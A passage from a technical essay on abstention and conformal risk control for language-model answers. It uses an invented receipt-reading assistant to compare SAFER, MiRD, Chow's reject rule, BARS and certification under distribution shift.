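With the same data, SAFER would abstain at any α below about 2.3%, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for 15 failures in 1,000 at 95% confidence. This threshold is higher than conformal risk control's because SAFER gives a stronger guarantee. Conformal risk control limits the failure rate on average over calibration sets, while SAFER limits it for all but 5% of them. The true sampling-failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.5%, so neither 15/1,001 nor 16/1,001 is a hard limit on the system's failure rate.

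The method that Hu and colleagues call MiRD, short for miscoverage risk decomposition, separates the two ways in which a returned set can fail:

P(set fails) = P(sampling failure) + P(filter removes every admissible answer | sampling succeeded) × P(sampling succeeded).

For the sampling term they prove a bound of (failures + 1)/(N + 1), on average over calibration sets, which is again 16/1,001 here, or about 1.6%. Adding the filter's risk level gives a limit on the total failure rate. If the firm wants at most 5% overall, sampling accounts for 1.6 points, so the filter may remove every admissible answer on about 3.4% of the other questions.

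The filter in MiRD needs an extra assumption, that calibration and deployment scores are exchangeable. At calibration, the method scores the reference answer to each question, including questions where sampling failed. At deployment, the relevant score belongs to the best admissible answer that the model sampled. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming exchangeable scores is stronger than assuming exchangeable questions. They argue that including the failed questions can only make the filter more lenient. In their tests on TriviaQA, total failures stayed below the limit for all eight models.

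They also report how often sampling failed on TriviaQA under different rules for matching an answer to the reference. A similarity rule accepts an answer if a sentence-comparison model gives it at least a certain score. The entailment rule accepts an answer if a language model judges that the answer and the reference imply each other.

| Model and matching rule | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
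|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity of at least 0.5 | 1.07% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity of at least 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity of at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Increasing the samples from 5 to 20 cuts the rate from 1.07% to 0.44% under the most lenient rule, and from 13.5% to 7.6% under the strictest similarity rule. With 20 samples from the smaller model, the rate ranges from 0.44% to 10.7% depending only on the matching rule. A lenient rule probably accepts some wrong answers and a strict one probably rejects some right ones, so a firm could lower its "minimum" by loosening the rule without helping any user.

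Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both call this risk irreducible, which is correct for anyone who can only filter a fixed set of samples. But in the table, the risk shrinks with more samples and with a larger model, so it can't be the floor of the task. Most trivia questions have a single answer on record, and their floor is close to zero.

The two quantities differ widely for the invented assistant. With 20 draws per question, it has about 15 sampling failures in 1,000, nearly all of them from Group D, where it never gives the second reading. Its minimum risk level is about 1.5%, which is well below the single-answer floor of 6.5% but above the floor of zero for sets of two answers. A prompt that asked the model to list every reading of the question could remove those 15 failures without changing the questions.

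### Ways out when α is below the floor

If α is below the floor for single answers, the firm has to change the input, the answer format, the questions it serves or α itself.

Asking can reduce failures because it adds information to the input. For an ideal version of the assistant, clarifying every ambiguous question would lower the failures to 50 in 1,000, which just meets the firm's 5% target. Replacing every photograph of a covered digit would lower them to 15. But current models often don't recognise when they need to ask.

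Returning a set of answers changes what counts as a success. In the example, two answers per question are enough to bring the failure rate to zero, but someone still has to choose between them. If a question had two readings and the assistant labels the amounts, the person who asked can choose easily because they know which reading they meant. If a digit was covered, whoever holds the receipt can check it. If a downstream program picks one of the two amounts for a payment with no other information, the failure rate returns to 6.5%.

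A set method's average failure rate is also a poor guide to how often its single-answer sets are wrong. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, warn against reading it that way. Suppose a system answers half of the questions with large sets that always contain the right answer, and the other half with single answers that are wrong 10% of the time. It meets a 5% target overall, but a user who relies on the single answers gets twice that error rate.

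The firm could restrict the inputs by making its app reject any photograph with a covered digit before the system receives the question. An ideal system would then fail on 15 of the remaining 900 questions, or 1.7%. Someone whose photograph is rejected can take a better one and get an answer, unless they no longer have the receipt. The failure rate doesn't count people who never get an answer, so the firm also has to report how many photographs it rejects.

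Relaxing α may be reasonable if errors are easy to correct. But an available system has to be able to reach the new α, and setting it above the floor doesn't guarantee that. The assistant now fails on 24% of questions, so a target of 7% would still require a much better system.

### Chow's rule for refusing

The remaining option is to refuse some questions. Refusal can bring the failure rate among answered questions below the Bayes error, since that limit applies only to systems that answer everything. C. K. Chow worked out the best way to do it in 1970. Let

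r(x) = 1 − max over y of P(y | x)

be the chance that the best guess on input x is wrong. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the system should answer when r(x) is below c and refuse when it is above. For a question with two possible answers and c = 0.2, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the system answers only if one of them has a probability above 0.8.

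In the invented example, r(x) is 0 for the 850 clear questions, 0.3 for the 50 with two readings and 0.5 for the 100 with covered digits. With c = 0.4, an ideal system refuses the questions with covered digits and answers the rest. Its total loss is 55, with 40 from refusals and 15 from errors, compared with 65 for answering every question.

Firms often find it hard to put a price on a refusal. They can instead aim to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the failure rate among answered questions at or below a target. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rule for this aim again has a threshold on r(x). The system answers every question with r(x) below the threshold, refuses every question above it, and answers a random share of those exactly on it.

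For a target of 1%, the ideal system answers all 850 clear questions and then adds questions with two readings, the next-lowest risk. If it answers m of those, it expects 0.3m failures in 850 + m answers, so

0.3m ≤ 0.01 × (850 + m),

which gives m ≤ 29.3. It answers 879 questions with 8.7 expected failures, and has to refuse the other 121.

| Failure rate among answered questions | Questions refused by an ideal system |
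|---|---|
| 6.5% | 0 |
| 5.0% | 34 |
| 1.7% | 100 |
| 1.0% | 121 |
| 0% | 150 |

Each refusal avoids fewer failures than the one before. On average, refusing a covered digit avoids 0.5 failures, refusing a question with two readings avoids 0.3, and refusing a clear question avoids none. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes this as a general property of Chow's rule, because one more refusal avoids a number of errors equal to the threshold on r(x) at that point.

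The number of refusals needed to reach a target error rate depends on how the risk is spread over inputs. Ndaoud and colleagues study two classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. If the classes are equally common and the centres are four standard deviations apart, the Bayes error is 2.3%. Refusing the 3.9% of cases nearest the midpoint lowers the error among the rest to 1%, because few cases lie near the midpoint but they account for much of the error. The covered digits are less favourable because all 100 carry the same risk, so no digit is a better candidate for refusal than another.

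Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a lower bound on refusals that requires only the overall failure rate μ. To reach a target α below μ, any method must refuse at least a share

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the inputs. For the ideal system with μ = 6.5% and α = 1%, that is 5.6%, or 56 questions, compared with the 121 it really has to refuse. The bound is reachable only if the system can refuse exactly the answers that would have been wrong, and no system can know in advance which of its guesses about a covered digit will be right.

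The bound is still a useful first check. The assistant's failure rate is 24%, so reaching 5% would mean refusing at least 20% of all questions. Kotte describes a similar case, in which an open model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24% when picking out names in news text. To reach a target of 10%, it had to refuse at least 15.6% of the inputs. When the targets were strict, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target.

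### Refusing without knowing the risk

Chow's rule assumes that r(x) is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are bad. Language models' own confidence is often a bad estimate. In Kotte's tests, the models' average stated confidence was 74% to 97%, while their actual error ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task.

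Agreement among samples is a common substitute. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when to stop sampling and when to refuse. BARS draws one answer at a time and tracks the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. Once the gap is clearly above a set minimum, it waits for several draws in a row to agree and then returns the most common answer. If the gap is still unclear after a fixed number of draws, BARS checks whether the remaining budget could settle the vote, and refuses if it could not.

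A version of BARS with proven error bounds needs many draws. In simulations with a limit of 1,000 draws, it answered every question when the gap was 0.8 but only 3% of questions when the gap was 0.4. The tests on a language model therefore used a practical version with no guarantee. Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to generate 16 answers to each of 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH. They compared BARS with a method that never refused and took a plurality vote over all 16 answers.

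| Test and method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, vote | 71 | 9 | 0 | 88.8% |
| GSM8K, BARS | 61 | 4 | 15 | 93.8% |
| MATH, vote | 59 | 21 | 0 | 73.8% |
| MATH, BARS | 33 | 7 | 40 | 82.5% |

On GSM8K, BARS avoided 5 wrong answers but gave up 10 right ones. On MATH, it avoided 14 and gave up 26. In Chow's terms, refusing those questions is worthwhile only if a refusal is less than about a third as bad as a wrong answer. The vote got 65% of the refused MATH questions right, although the abstract describes them as ones that the model can't solve. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap on both tests, so 80 questions are too few to establish that BARS improved accuracy. BARS did use fewer draws, about 6 per question on GSM8K and 8 on MATH.

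Liu and colleagues state clearly that the method's main limit is that it certifies which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is right, so a consistently wrong model passes the test. In the invented example with many draws, the most common answer makes up 100% of answers in Group D, 90% in Group A, 60% in Group B and 50% in Group C. If the firm answers only when the share is at least 90%, it refuses Groups B and C. The other 750 questions produce 15 failures, a rate of 2%.

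That is a big improvement on 24%, but a stricter cut-off raises the failure rate. If the firm requires a share above 90%, it answers only Group D and fails 30% of the time. No cut-off on agreement can get the rate below 2%, because the questions with two readings have the highest agreement. Real tests are less tidy, and some right answers would have a share of 60% and be withheld too.

This reversal also affects the guarantees, because Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method, conformal risk control, can fail badly if a more cautious setting can increase the loss. The method can limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, since that share never rises as the system refuses more. But the failure rate among answered questions can rise, as it does here. Kotte's procedure avoids this problem by testing cut-offs one at a time, from the strictest down, and stopping at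 the first one that misses the target. On the invented assistant with many draws, it would test Group D first, find a failure rate of 30% and certify no cut-off.

### What happens to the refused questions

Ndaoud and colleagues suggest passing the hard cases to human experts. This helps if the system refused because of its own weaknesses, since a person can read the total on a Group B form correctly. It doesn't help with an open question if the expert sees only the same photograph.

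The ideal system refuses 121 questions to reach a 1% failure rate. If those questions go to a reviewer with the same inputs, the reviewer will get about half of the 100 covered digits wrong, and about 30% of the 21 questions with two readings. That adds roughly 56 failures to the system's own 9, for a total of 65 in 1,000. The firm can truthfully report that its system has a 1% failure rate, but its customers still get wrong answers at the floor rate of 6.5%. To do better, the reviewer has to telephone the customer or find the original document, so refusing is a slower way for the system to request more information.

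If nobody handles the refused questions, the loss falls on the people who sent them. In the example, these aren't a random sample but people with a damaged receipt or an ambiguous question, and no amount of extra computing will get them an answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a refusal by BARS means only that its rule and budget weren't enough, so the firm can also try more draws or a different model. A different model would help in Group B if it lacked the fault, but it couldn't recover a covered digit.

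### When deployment differs from calibration

All these guarantees fail if new questions stop resembling the calibration set. Suppose the ideal system meets the 5% target with a rule that answers two-thirds of the covered-digit questions. Then a new phone app makes it easier to cover part of the page, and covered digits rise from 100 to 200 in every 1,000 questions. The same rule now produces about 82 failures in 933 answers, a rate of 8.8%, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds even though the system hasn't changed.

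Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds by calibrating them on one dataset and deploying them on another where the model's failure rate was above the target. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The adaptive threshold, which moves after each graded answer, also missed in 14 of 16 at each of seven step sizes. It did much better when the inputs changed gradually over time, cutting the rate of violations from 60% to 4%.

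The adaptive result deserves some caution because, in the update formula as Kotte prints it, an error lowers the score an answer needs, which would make the system answer more often. If the experiments used that formula, they provide little evidence about adaptive methods in general. The fixed-threshold result doesn't depend on the formula.

Kotte also ran a monitor that was given the right answer to every question, including the refused ones. It correctly certified none of the 16 transfers, since the system was missing the target. On data where the target was feasible, the monitor still let the system answer 65% to 97% of questions. But a firm that gets the right answer to every question soon after the question arrives has little need for the assistant, so in practice the monitor would have to rely on a sample of right answers.

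Some changes can't be detected without new labels. If the share of people who mean the first reading when they ask "How much was the bill?" fell from 70% to 30%, the photographs and the wording would look the same as before. The assistant would keep giving the first reading, and its sampling failures would rise from 15 to 35 in 1,000, more than twice the 1.6% that the calibration data supported. The firm would find out only by asking a new sample of users what they meant.
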